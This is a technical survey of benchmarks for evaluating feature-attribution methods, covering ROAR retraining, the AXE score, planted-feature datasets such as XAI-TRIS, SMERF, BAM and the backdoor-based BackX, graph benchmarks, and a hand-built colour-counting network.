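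A comparison of two random rankings gives stronger evidence that the shape of the removed area affects accuracy after retraining. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2% when they removed one rectangle at a random position. At 90% removal, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. Neither ranking uses the network, so the whole difference comes from the shape of the removed area. An isolated missing pixel is much easier to infer from its surroundings than a missing head.

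This casts some doubt on the success of VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Part of the two methods' lead may therefore come from the shape of their masks. Song and colleagues advise reporting how blurry the maps are along with the ROAR scores, rather than abandoning ROAR.

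### The features that ROAR leaves behind

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, November 2025) gives a further explanation for the worse-than-random results. ROAR removes pixels from the highest score down, so it removes those with the most negative scores last, even though a strongly negative score also marks an important pixel.

Their handwritten digits show how this helps the new network. Part of a 7 looks like a 1, so those pixels can count against the answer 7, receive negative scores and stay in the image after the removal. In pictures of a 1, the same stroke counts in favour of the answer and is removed. The new network can learn that a stroke shaped like a 1 means 7.

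Cai and colleagues compared ROAR with the reverse procedure, which retrains the network on only the highest-scoring pixels. Hooker and colleagues had also tried the reverse procedure but found that it hardly distinguished the attribution methods. The table gives the accuracy of networks retrained on 10% of the pixels. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR10 and STL10 contain small photographs.

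| Dataset | Pixels kept | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Lowest scores (ROAR) | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| | Highest scores | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | **99.0%** |
| CIFAR10 | Lowest scores (ROAR) | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| | Highest scores | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | **83.9%** |
| STL10 | Lowest scores (ROAR) | 60.2% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
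| | Highest scores | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% | **72.0%** |

A good method should give low accuracy in the ROAR rows and high accuracy in the others. In the ROAR rows, no method beat random, as in 2018. When Cai and colleagues kept the highest-scoring features instead of removing them, all three methods matched or beat random. Integrated Gradients came first on every dataset, though its lead on CIFAR10 was within the variation between runs.

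The rows also support the explanation based on signs. On CIFAR10, the pixels that SmoothGrad scored lowest were as useful as those it scored highest, and both sets were far more useful than random pixels. This makes sense for a gradient, since a large negative value means brightening the pixel would lower the output, so the pixel matters. Hooker and colleagues had found that squaring the scores, which removes the signs, lifted the basic methods slightly above random. However, leakage from the mask could also raise accuracy at both ends of the ranking, and the table cannot separate the two causes.

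Cai and colleagues prefer the reverse procedure partly because it ranks Integrated Gradients first, as they think theory predicts. This is a weak argument, because the test is meant to find out which method is best. When they tested a transformer called SwinT on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients did about as well as random, and they blamed the method instead of the test. Their reason is plausible. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, the input $(1, 1)$ and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero, although changing either one changes the output. But if they can blame the test for one surprising result and the method for another, the experiments do not validate the test.

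Their other proposal keeps the evaluation closer to the model under study by freezing the original network and retraining only its last layer, using a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the training time. The hidden layers still process the image as they did before, and the procedure is about 100 times faster. On the three small datasets, it ranked the methods in the same order as full retraining on the highest-scoring pixels.

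### Randomising the model

Researchers can also check an attribution method without altering any image, by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and computing the attribution again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot describe what the network learned. Poolpol and colleagues credit such checks to Adebayo and co-workers, who showed that some methods are insensitive to the network's weights or to its training labels. An edge filter fails because it does not use the network at all. A faithful method must pass, but passing is far from sufficient to show that a method is faithful. A program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because it would draw a completely different map for each network, but its maps would be meaningless.

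### Every score has a favourite explainer

Even with perfectly familiar inputs, there would be a problem with using the model's response to changes as a neutral test. Many scores measure how well an attribution predicts the output near an input. Rawal and colleagues write them in a common form:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \sum_{n \in \mathcal{N}_x} F\big( f(n),\; f(x) + \phi \cdot (n - x) \big)$$

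The set $\mathcal{N}_x$ contains altered versions $n$ of the input $x$. The attribution $\phi$ provides the slopes used to predict the output for each $n$, and $F$ measures the error of that prediction. Anyone can define an attribution method that returns whichever $\phi$ makes the total error smallest, and that method gets the best score by definition.

Some familiar methods are optimal in this sense. If $F$ is the squared error and the altered inputs come from adding random noise, the optimal attribution is LIME. As the noise shrinks towards zero, it becomes the gradient. If the altered inputs replace combinations of features with their average values and the sum has suitable weights, the optimal attribution is SHAP.

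The choice of altered inputs determines which attribution scores best. For example, the one-feature model $f(z) = z^3$ has a gradient of 3 at $z = 1$. The line through $(1, 1)$ that best fits the outputs at 0 and 2 has a slope of 4, and the average slope from a baseline of 0 is 1.

| Altered inputs | Error of slope 3 | Error of slope 4 | Error of slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.1 | **0.002** | 0.021 | 0.083 |
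| 0 and 2 | 20 | **18** | 36 |
| 0 only | 4 | 9 | **0** |

Each slope scores best on the inputs that match its own definition. A benchmark built on one row of this table would rank one method as more faithful than the others only because that method's definition resembles the benchmark's.

The argument extends to scores that use only the ranking. Rawal and colleagues discuss two, both from the OpenXAI benchmark. PGI adds random noise to the top-ranked features and measures how much the output changes, so a high value is good. PGU does the same to the bottom-ranked features, so a low value is good. Unlike LIME's objective, PGI does not compare the change with any prediction. Rawal and colleagues therefore overstate the likeness when they describe the two as interchangeable apart from PGI's use of absolute errors. But a computer can still search for the features with the highest PGI.

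Hase and colleagues searched directly for explanations that score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their method starts with a set of words, changes it slightly, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. On BoolQ with ordinary models, it reached a comprehensiveness of 72.8, compared with 52.0 for LIME. For sufficiency, even picking the best of many random sets beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. These results show that the search optimises the score well, but they are evidence of better explanations only if the score measures what the reader wants to know.

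A score can have an optimum without being flawed. Accuracy has an optimal classifier, but it isn't circular because the labels exist independently of the classifier. It is also reasonable for LIME to win when the user wants to predict the effect of small random changes. In Shanklin and colleagues' terms, the user has then chosen the comparisons to suit a purpose. The circularity matters when researchers choose the altered inputs for convenience and present the winner as the most faithful method in general.

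### Predicting the output from the top features

AXE, the alternative that Rawal and colleagues propose, never runs the model on an altered input. It scores an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's output across the real data. For a given patient, the procedure is:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest scores, ignoring signs.
2. Using only those features, find the $k$ patients in the dataset who are most similar.
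3. Predict the model's output for this patient from its outputs for those neighbours.

A method's AXE score is the share of patients for whom this prediction is correct. The set of features can differ between patients because each patient has a separate explanation.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that returns 1 if $X_1 > 0$ and ignores $X_2$. The data form four clusters centred on $(2, 2)$, $(-2, 2)$, $(-2, -2)$ and $(2, -2)$. For a point at $(2, 2)$, neighbours with a similar $X_1$ nearly all have an output of 1, so attributing the output to $X_1$ scores about 1. Neighbours with a similar $X_2$ are split between the two outputs, so attributing it to $X_2$ scores about 0.5. PGI scores both attributions zero unless the noise is large enough to move the point across the boundary at $X_1 = 0$, and noise that large also produces inputs outside the clusters.

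In the diabetes example from the start of this report, the AXE scores were 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for Integrated Gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for gradients. The calculation used four features and five neighbours, so each step of 0.2, including the gap between SHAP and Integrated Gradients, corresponds to one neighbouring patient. Those two methods disagreed about whether BMI counted for or against diabetes, and AXE cannot settle that because it ignores the signs of attributions.

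### Ten disguised models

The main evidence for AXE comes from models built to hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP, using a method that Slack and co-workers had developed. On real people, such a model bases its decisions on a protected feature, such as race or sex. On the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, it switches to a harmless feature, the foil. LIME and SHAP then attribute its decisions to the foil, although the protected feature determined every real decision.

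Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from two criminal justice datasets and one on lending. Instead of running attribution methods, they wrote the explanations by hand, each naming a single feature. A score passed if it rated the explanation that named the protected feature above those that named a foil. AXE passed all ten tests, while PGI failed three and PGU failed seven. Here are the PGI and AXE scores for two of the models that were built to fool LIME:

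| Dataset | Score (higher is better) | Names the protected feature | Names the foil | Names another feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | PGI | 0.032 | **0.148** | 0.018 |
| | AXE | **1.000** | 0.680 | 0.617 |
| COMPAS | PGI | 0.006 | 0 | **0.067** |
| | AXE | **0.992** | 0.739 | 0.534 |

PGI failed the German Credit test. It passed the COMPAS test, but gave its highest score there to explanations that named neither the protected feature nor the foil. The same happened with another COMPAS model, so PGI did worse than its three failures suggest.

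The tests show that the same manipulation can fool both an attribution method and a score if they rely on artificial inputs. The tests also suit AXE particularly well. On real data, the protected feature alone determines each model's output, so nearest neighbours can predict the output from that feature almost perfectly. Explanations that named a foil scored between 0.68 and 0.77, so no foil closely tracked the protected feature.

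### An exact copy of a used feature

AXE does worse when another feature tracks the one that the model uses. Suppose a hospital's records contain two identical glucose columns, and a model predicts diabetes from the first column only. If one explanation names the first column and another names the second, they get the same AXE score, because each patient's nearest neighbours are the same whichever column we use.

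Only the first explanation is faithful to the model. If a clerk mistypes the first column, the prediction can change, but a mistake in the second column has no effect. Changing one column at a time would show this, but it would create a patient with two different glucose levels, which no patient in the data has. AXE excludes such inputs by design.

An exact copy is an extreme case, but close substitutes are common. Suppose a lending model decides by race alone, and a yes-or-no feature based on postcode matches race for 95% of applicants in each area. With enough neighbours and a majority vote, an explanation that names the postcode would get an AXE score of about 0.95, compared with 1 for the correct explanation, which names race. An auditor who saw only the postcode explanation would have no reason to suspect it. The ten tests include no such case, although the postcode would be a natural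 foil for a lender that wanted to hide its use of race.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, January 2026) is a shorter workshop paper from the same group. It repeats the ten tests with the same results and no new experiments, but presents them as a case of the Rashomon effect. The original discriminatory model and its disguised versions use the same feature to make similar predictions on real people, so their explanations should agree. When two models make similar predictions in different ways, a good evaluation should favour explanations that differ.

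AXE cannot meet the second requirement when two models make identical predictions. It takes only the dataset, the model's outputs on that dataset and the explanations as inputs. A model that relies on the first glucose column and a model that relies on the second have the same outputs for every patient, so AXE gives any explanation the same score for both. A better way of finding neighbours would not change this. Telling the models apart requires inspecting them or running them on records in which the two columns differ.

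## Planting the relevant features in the training data

AXE cannot tell the two glucose columns apart because they agree in every record. Researchers who make their own data can avoid such ties by deciding in advance which feature carries the information. Most benchmarks of this kind follow the same recipe:

1. Generate inputs, or alter real ones, so that a known feature determines the label.
2. Train a model on the result until it is accurate.
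3. Compute attributions and check how much of the score falls on the planted feature.

For the classifier that recognised tumours by a small cross at the bottom of the X-ray, a researcher planting features would draw the cross on purpose and use its pixels as the reference answer. The scores are often the same as for human annotations, such as the share of attribution inside a region, but the region is now where the researcher put the information rather than where a radiologist would look. The inputs can also be text, graphs or, as in XAI-Bench, tables of numbers drawn from chosen distributions.

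A planted feature is the right ground truth for judging attributions only if the model learned that feature and nothing else. High accuracy does not guarantee this. The five benchmarks below date from 2019 to 2024 and differ mainly in how they try to ensure it. Their rankings of attribution methods are outdated, but researchers still use their designs.

### Shapes hidden in noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built the fully synthetic images on which Gjølbye and colleagues later tested PatternLocal. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. In three of the four tasks, the image is a weighted sum

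$$x = \alpha\, a + (1 - \alpha)\, \eta,$$

where $a$ is the shape, $\eta$ is the background and $\alpha$ sets how clearly the shape stands out.

| Task | What determines the class |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | The same two shapes, but multiplied into the background instead of added |
| Moving shapes | A T or an L, in any position and any of four orientations |
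| Combination | Both shapes are always present. In one class they are both bright or both dark, and in the other one is bright and one is dark |

The combination task works like the two coins in the earlier example, since neither shape says anything about the class by itself.

The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a greyscale photograph. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, which turns the pixels just outside a shape into suppressor variables. The benchmark counts any attribution to these pixels as an error.

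The reference answer is the set of pixels in the shape. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes both possible positions, because a missing T is as informative as an L. One score, precision, is the share of the k top-ranked pixels that fall inside the reference, where k is the number of pixels in the reference. The other score is based on how far the attribution would have to move to match the reference, and it equals 1 for a perfect match.

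Clark, Wilming and Haufe acknowledge that a network may need only part of a shape. They designed both scores to penalise such omissions lightly, but only the distance score does so reliably. Suppose a T has four blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, and a network recognises it by the central block. A faithful map highlights those 16 pixels. Precision is calculated over the 64 highest-scoring pixels, so it also counts 48 pixels with negligible scores. These may all lie outside the T, in which case precision is only 0.25. The distance score stays above 0.96, because spreading the attribution over the whole T would move it by at most three pixels on average, in an image that is 89 pixels from corner to corner.

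The study covered 16 attribution methods and three types of model. Smoothed backgrounds lowered the scores in most cases. With these backgrounds, an edge filter that ignores the network beat nearly all the methods on the moving shapes and the combination task, although the networks classified at least 99.5% of test images correctly. The filter probably did well because the smoothed background has almost no edges, so the outline of the shape stands out.

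Different types of network also produced very different maps for the same task. Clark, Wilming and Haufe warn that such inconsistency could make people distrust the models. Some of the inconsistency may be due to the Rashomon effect, with each map faithful to its own network.

### Letters and boxes

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, wanted to control how complicated the network's reasoning is. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images with up to three white objects in random positions. These are a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. With three options for the letter and two for each box, there are 12 combinations. Seven rules assign the labels, including these four:

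| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
| Letter | 0 for A, 1 for B |
| Large box | 1 if it is present, otherwise 0 |
| Both boxes | 1 if both are present, otherwise 0 |
| Conditional | If the small box is present, the large box decides. If not, the letter decides |

After training a network on one rule, Kim and colleagues test it on new images from every combination the rule covers. If the network is almost always right under the "both boxes" rule, swapping an A for a B leaves its prediction unchanged, while removing either box from a pair changes it. The altered images are in-distribution because the training data contained nearly every combination, which is an advantage over deletion tests on ordinary photographs.

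The main score is the share of attribution on the relevant objects, and a method succeeds if this exceeds 0.5. A second score is the share on irrelevant objects. Under the two simple rules, letter and large box, most methods succeeded on average, but their scores fell as more objects appeared in the image, even though the rule had not changed.

The other five rules, which involve several objects, were much harder. Kim and colleagues counted how often each method succeeded on images with both relevant and irrelevant objects. With one exception, no method succeeded for every such combination under any of the five rules. Integrated Gradients was among the best methods, but it highlighted essentially every object in the image whatever the rule, so a person could not have worked out from its maps which rule the network followed.

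The black background may have helped some methods. Gradients and SmoothGrad did badly even under the simple rules, while input times gradient and Integrated Gradients did well. If black has the value zero, methods that multiply by the input give the background no attribution, as with the crow's black feathers. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case score was far below 0.5, even under the simple rules.

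The reference also leaves out evidence that comes from a feature's absence. Under the conditional rule, an image with an A and no small box gets its label from the letter. The absence of the small box matters too, because adding one would make the label depend on the large box instead. But the small box could have appeared almost anywhere, so there is no region for a correct map to highlight.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

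A semi-natural dataset is real data altered so that a known feature determines the label. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced an early one, called BAM, made by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. BAM has 1,000 images for each pairing of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, so the kind of object is independent of the kind of scene.

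Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same 100,000 images. They then removed each part in turn:

| Network's task | Full image | Object removed | Scene replaced with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Name the scene | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, so each network depends on the part of the image it has to classify. The object should therefore receive more attribution in the object network than in the scene network. Using this comparison as the reference answer removes the need to specify how much attribution the object should receive in either network.

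Grad-CAM was the best of the feature attribution methods by this measure. Guided Backprop hardly distinguished the two networks. Another test used only the scene network and checked whether the pasted object received less attribution than the patch of scene it covered. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on this test, although the gradient had done poorly in the comparison between networks.

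In a third test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to an image hardly changed the network's output. Apart from Grad-CAM and the gradient, most methods gave the dog much more attribution than the scene behind it in over 80% of images. These methods failed badly at measuring the dog's total contribution. It is less clear whether they misjudged individual pixels, because the adjustment may have balanced pixels that raise the output against others that lower it.

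Yang and Kim also varied how informative the dog was. When they pasted dogs into every bamboo forest and no other scene, removing the dog cut the scene network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's importance, while most other methods' scores changed much less.

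In the first case, the network was still right 78% of the time without the dog. It used both the dog and the forest, and the way the data was constructed doesn't determine how much attribution each should get.

### Removing the competing cue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, argue that planting a cue is weak evidence that a model relies on it if the original image also predicts the label. They re-examined a dataset that Adebayo and co-workers had built, in which dogs and birds each had their own backgrounds and the background was treated as the correct attribution. They found that a network trained on this data could be highly accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together.

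Their solution is to scramble the labels before adding the cue. Starting with photographs of two bird species, they keep each label with probability $r$ and switch it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original photograph can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r).$$

At $r = 0.5$ the new label is independent of the species. The next step is to alter part of every image in one class, for example by adding a watermark or changing the brightness. Any network that does clearly better than $p^*$ must be using the alteration.

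With 200 test images and $p^* = 0.5$, the chance of getting at least 190 right without the cue is below one in $10^{43}$, so luck is not a realistic explanation.

The reference region covers every place where an alteration could occur, even in unaltered images. Suppose images in one class have a watermark at the top and images in the other have one at the bottom. A network can recognise the second class by the empty strip at the top, so attribution to that strip is correct. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks often counted it as an error.

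They trained 100 networks with random labels and five kinds of alteration, and 70% of these exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, they expected almost all the attribution to fall in the reference region. None of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution in the reference regions. These regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a map that gave every pixel the same score would have reached 40%.

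As accuracy rose during training, the network must have relied more and more on the alteration, but only SHAP, and only with watermarks, showed a clear matching rise in attribution.

Zhou and colleagues also varied $r$ to see whether attributions would shift back to the bird as the bird became informative again. If we apply the Shapley value to accuracy, treating the altered region and the rest of the image as two players, the altered region should receive at least $1.5 - r$ of the total attribution for a perfect network, which is 100% at $r = 0.5$ and at least 70% at $r = 0.8$. SHAP's attribution to the region declined as expected for watermarks but not for the other alterations.

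Requiring all attribution to fall inside the altered region is too strict for some of these alterations. To tell whether a patch of a photograph is brighter than it should be, a network has to compare it with its surroundings, which makes the surroundings suppressor variables. Random labels guarantee that nothing outside the patch predicts the label on its own, but the network can still use the pixels there. The problem is smaller for a watermark, which a network can recognise by its shape.

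The same procedure works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Zhou and colleagues treated the network's attention weights as attributions. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

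This is strong evidence against reading attention as attribution in such a network. A likely reason is that a layer before the attention layer processes the whole review in both directions and mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's representation. Attention on "beer" can then pass on information about the "the" in front of it.

### A trigger that overrides the picture

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker builds into a network. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and gives them all the same false label. The trained network behaves normally on clean images but assigns the false label to any image containing the trigger. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) turned this attack into a benchmark called BackX.

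They stamp the trigger on a test image, apply the attribution method to the false prediction, and replace the top-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean original. If the method has found the trigger, the network should stop giving the false label. They record how often the network still gives that label (lower is better) and the trigger recall, which is the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the highest-scoring pixels.

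Restoring original pixels disturbs the image less than covering them with grey. It also works when the network needs only part of the trigger, because restoring that part is enough to undo the false prediction. Trigger recall would penalise a map that correctly left out the unused part.

The triggers worked in up to 100% of cases. Yang and colleagues compared nine attribution methods on small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet. Gradient-based methods and those that integrate gradients along a path generally beat Grad-CAM and a related method. The researchers chose the settings partly by their results on the same benchmark, so the comparison is between favourable versions of each group. For example, the main comparison used the absolute values of gradient scores because gradients did better that way.

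BackX also assumes that the baseline is the clean image. The trigger explains all of the difference in the model's output between the stamped image and the clean one, since nothing else has changed. With the clean image as its baseline, Integrated Gradients would give every pixel outside the trigger a score of zero. But it usually uses a black image as its baseline, and the rest of the picture can contribute to the difference from that. Some of the attributions that BackX counts as errors may therefore be correct for a black baseline.

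### A network that ignored half the plan

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that planting features in the training data can go badly wrong. Its example is a dataset of only two images, one for each class. One image has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left. The other has a round object in the centre and another at the lower right. The intended reference answer was both objects in each image.

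The trained network classified both training images correctly. Zhang and colleagues then split each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network's accuracy was still 100% on the edge objects, but 50% on the central ones, no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network had completely ignored the central objects.

If so, a faithful attribution would highlight only the object at the edge, but the benchmark would penalize it and give a perfect score to an attribution that highlighted both.

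The training set had two images, and either cue alone determined the class, so training put little pressure on the network to learn both. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often it occurs in larger benchmarks. "Completely" also overstates the evidence, because accuracy measures only whether the predicted class is right. The central object may still have changed the network's confidence when the edge object was present. Zhang and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by setting a network's weights by hand.

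When an attribution disagrees with the planted answer, the fault may lie with the attribution method or with a model that learned something else. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) names this general difficulty and gives an example from synthetic data in the OpenXAI benchmark. The data consist of clusters of points, each with its own list of relevant features. For one cluster, the list omits the horizontal feature, but the trained network's nearest decision boundary separates that cluster from its neighbour along the horizontal axis. An attribution that credits the horizontal feature therefore describes the network correctly but disagrees with the list.

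### Planted patterns in graphs

Graph neural networks take networks of connected points, or nodes, such as molecules or social networks, and classify each node by passing information along the connections. An explanation usually picks out the nodes or connections that mattered. To test explanations, researchers often plant small patterns in random graphs, such as a "house" made of a square with a triangle on top, and label nodes by their place in the pattern. They then use the pattern as the reference answer.

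Faber and co-workers (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, list several pitfalls of this approach, which Chaszczewicz (2023) reviews in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*:

- The network may treat one class as its default and choose it when it finds no evidence for the others. No part of the graph is then evidence for that class.
- The graph may contain redundant evidence, so that the network needs only some of what the researcher planted.
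- The reference may be trivial to find, for example because it consists of a node's closest neighbours. A method that ignores the network can then score well.
- The network may be too inaccurate to have learned the pattern, or its architecture may lead it to use the evidence in an unexpected way.

The house contains redundant evidence. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the whole house led to the right prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square or the triangle alone. A method that returns only the square may be reporting exactly what the network uses, but the benchmark marks its explanation as incomplete.

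Redesigned graph benchmarks are meant to allow only one possible explanation. In the infection task, a node's class is its distance from the nearest infected node, and the explanation is the path between them. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) uses this task but keeps only nodes with a single shortest path to an infected node. It also leaves out the class for distances of five or more, which has no path to find. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a graph generator designed to avoid redundant and trivial explanations.

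A unique path removes the redundancy, but it still doesn't fully explain why a node belongs to its class. A node is at distance three only if no node within two steps is infected. Infecting one of those nodes would change the class, so the output of a network that has learned the task must depend on them, even though most of them are not on the path.

### What the safeguards establish

The benchmarks use three main checks that a network learned what the researcher planted. Each rules out a different mistake.

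| Safeguard | Example | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that leave no other cue | Zhou and colleagues' random labels | An accurate network must use the planted cue | Which part of the cue it uses, and whether other pixels help it read the cue |
| Testing the network without the cue | The removed objects in BAM and SMERF | The network's accuracy depends on the cue | Which part of the cue matters, and whether a drop is due to the image looking odd |
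| Trigger success rate | The stamped images in BackX | Adding the cue is enough to change the prediction | Whether the network needs the whole trigger |

The random labels give the strongest guarantee about a network as a whole, because the guarantee holds for any architecture and requires no altered test images. However, attributions explain single predictions, and the random labels do not show how the network reached its answer for a particular image. A network that is right 95% of the time may have reached some of its answers in another way.

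Researchers can run removal tests on the image that an attribution explains, but these tests can miss redundant cues. For example, with $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1. Researchers also need to test each cue alone, which is how Zhang and colleagues found that their network relied on the edge objects.

Trigger success has the opposite weakness, because a trigger that changes the prediction every time may contain many pixels that weren't needed to change it. It does give clear evidence of cause and effect, since it compares the same photograph with and without the cue.

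A careful benchmark could combine the three by scrambling the labels, checking the cue's effect on every image it uses for scoring, and then restoring the cue piece by piece to see which parts matter. This would show much more accurately which pixels the network depends on, but not how to divide the credit among them. The benchmark could therefore expose a method that highlights the wrong area, but it could not determine which of two methods is better if both highlight the right area and divide the credit differently within it.

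### Whether artificial cues are easier to attribute

A watermark has sharp edges and looks much the same in every image, whereas the features that distinguish two bird species are spread over the plumage and beak and vary with pose and light. We might therefore expect attribution methods to do better on the watermark. Yang and Kim similarly assume that BAM is an easier test than real images, and argue that a method that fails it will probably fail harder tests too.

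Some results support this. In SMERF, the worst-case scores fell when photographs replaced the black background, although the cues were still white letters and boxes. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, SHAP gave its most sensible results with watermarks, and methods often detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence.

Visibility alone explains little, though. Zhou and colleagues varied how visible each alteration was, for example by changing the font size of a watermark, but only SHAP with watermarks consistently gave the more visible versions more attribution. In BackX, Yang and colleagues found that more visible triggers were no easier to locate. They suggest that a network learns an obvious trigger with only small changes to its weights, which leaves less for an attribution method to detect.

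An attribution method can also score well just because the planted cue is conspicuous. In the cat and dog photographs described earlier, five methods highlighted a watermark whether or not it had helped to predict the class. A benchmark in which the watermark is always relevant would count all of this highlighting as correct. BAM guards against this by testing methods with the same object on two networks, only one of which relies on the object for its predictions.

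The form of the cue may matter more than whether it is artificial. Grad-CAM did best in BAM, where the pasted object was between a third and a half the size of the scene, and was among the weaker methods in BackX, where finding the trigger required much finer detail. This comparison is rough because the two benchmarks also use different scores and networks, but an effect of cue size would fit the results for pituitary tumours, which were too small for Grad-CAM's coarse grid. If cue size determines how methods rank, a method could fail on a fine artificial trigger and still do well on a large natural object, contrary to Yang and Kim's argument.

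None of these studies compares an artificial cue with a natural one in the same network. That comparison would require knowing which natural features the network uses, and researchers planted artificial cues because they didn't know this.

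## Taking the reference answer from the model itself

A planted feature is a property of the data, and a network may learn only part of it, as Zhang and colleagues found with the network that relied on the objects at the edge. Two kinds of benchmark avoid this problem by taking the reference answer from the network instead. In one, researchers set the network's weights by hand, so they know every step of its calculation. In the other, they train a network in the usual way and use interventions, which are controlled changes to one part of an input at a time, to measure how much each part matters.

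Either way, researchers must choose a rule for turning the network's behaviour into scores, and many of the results below depend on that choice.

### A network that counts colours

Zhang and colleagues built AttributionLab around a network with hand-set weights that finds the most common colour in an image, excluding the background. Each image has four patches, each with its own colour, on a dark grey background of RGB (20, 20, 20). Every pixel in a patch has a 50% chance of being grey, so a method that highlights whole patches makes mistakes.

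The network's basic component is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Three ReLUs can test whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

The result is 1 if $x > i$ and 0 otherwise. Combining two such tests gives $I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x))$, which is 1 only if $x$ equals $N$. A detector for the colour $(R, G, B)$ applies one of these tests to each of a pixel's three values:

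$$C(r, g, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

For the orange (255, 127, 0), a pixel of exactly that shade gives $1 + 1 + 1 - 2 = 1$. If its blue value is 9 instead of 0, the result is $1 + 1 + 0 - 2 = 0$. Later layers count the detections of each colour, and a final softmax step converts the counts into probabilities that add up to 1.

Zhang and colleagues designed the network so that adding or removing any relevant pixel changes the output (sensitivity) and every relevant pixel changes it by the same amount (symmetry). The reference answer therefore gives 1 to each pixel of the most common colour, −1 to each pixel of the other patch colours and 0 to the background.

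The symmetry holds for the counts but not for the probabilities. Suppose an image has 10 orange, 8 blue and 3 green pixels, which gives orange a probability of 0.8801. Removing a blue pixel raises this to 0.9517, while removing a green one raises it only to 0.8805. The blue pixel's effect is about 160 times as large, yet the reference gives both pixels −1. The reference is correct about which pixels matter and in which direction, but it does not measure how much each one changes the probability.

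### How attribution methods did on the colour counter

Zhang and colleagues use the network to look for counterexamples. Developers usually intend an attribution method to work for any network, so a method that fails on this one is not reliable in general, though a method that passes may still fail on other networks. The pass mark is an F1 score of 0.5, which combines precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) with recall (the share of the reference that the attribution recovers).

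The network also behaves arbitrarily on out-of-distribution inputs, as trained networks do. Extra channels switch on for any colour other than the background and patch colours, including black, and random connections carry their signals into the counting layers.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, an approximation of SHAP for neural networks | Passes if we ignore signs, but fails on the positive and negative pixels separately because it often confuses them |
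| LIME, which scores groups of neighbouring pixels | Passes or fails depending on the algorithm that forms the groups |
| Integrated Gradients and occlusion | Pass with a dark grey baseline and fail with a black one |
| Grad-CAM and two methods that optimise a mask | Pass on the positive pixels, against a blurred reference, but cannot show negative effects |

As with BackX, the result for Integrated Gradients is partly a matter of definition. With a black baseline, some of the difference in output comes from the background changing from an unfamiliar black to a familiar grey, so crediting the background is correct for that baseline. It counts as an error against the reference because Zhang and colleagues chose dark grey to stand for absence. The practical warning still holds, because the two baselines look almost the same to a person, and someone explaining a trained network rarely knows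 which colour, if any, is neutral for it.

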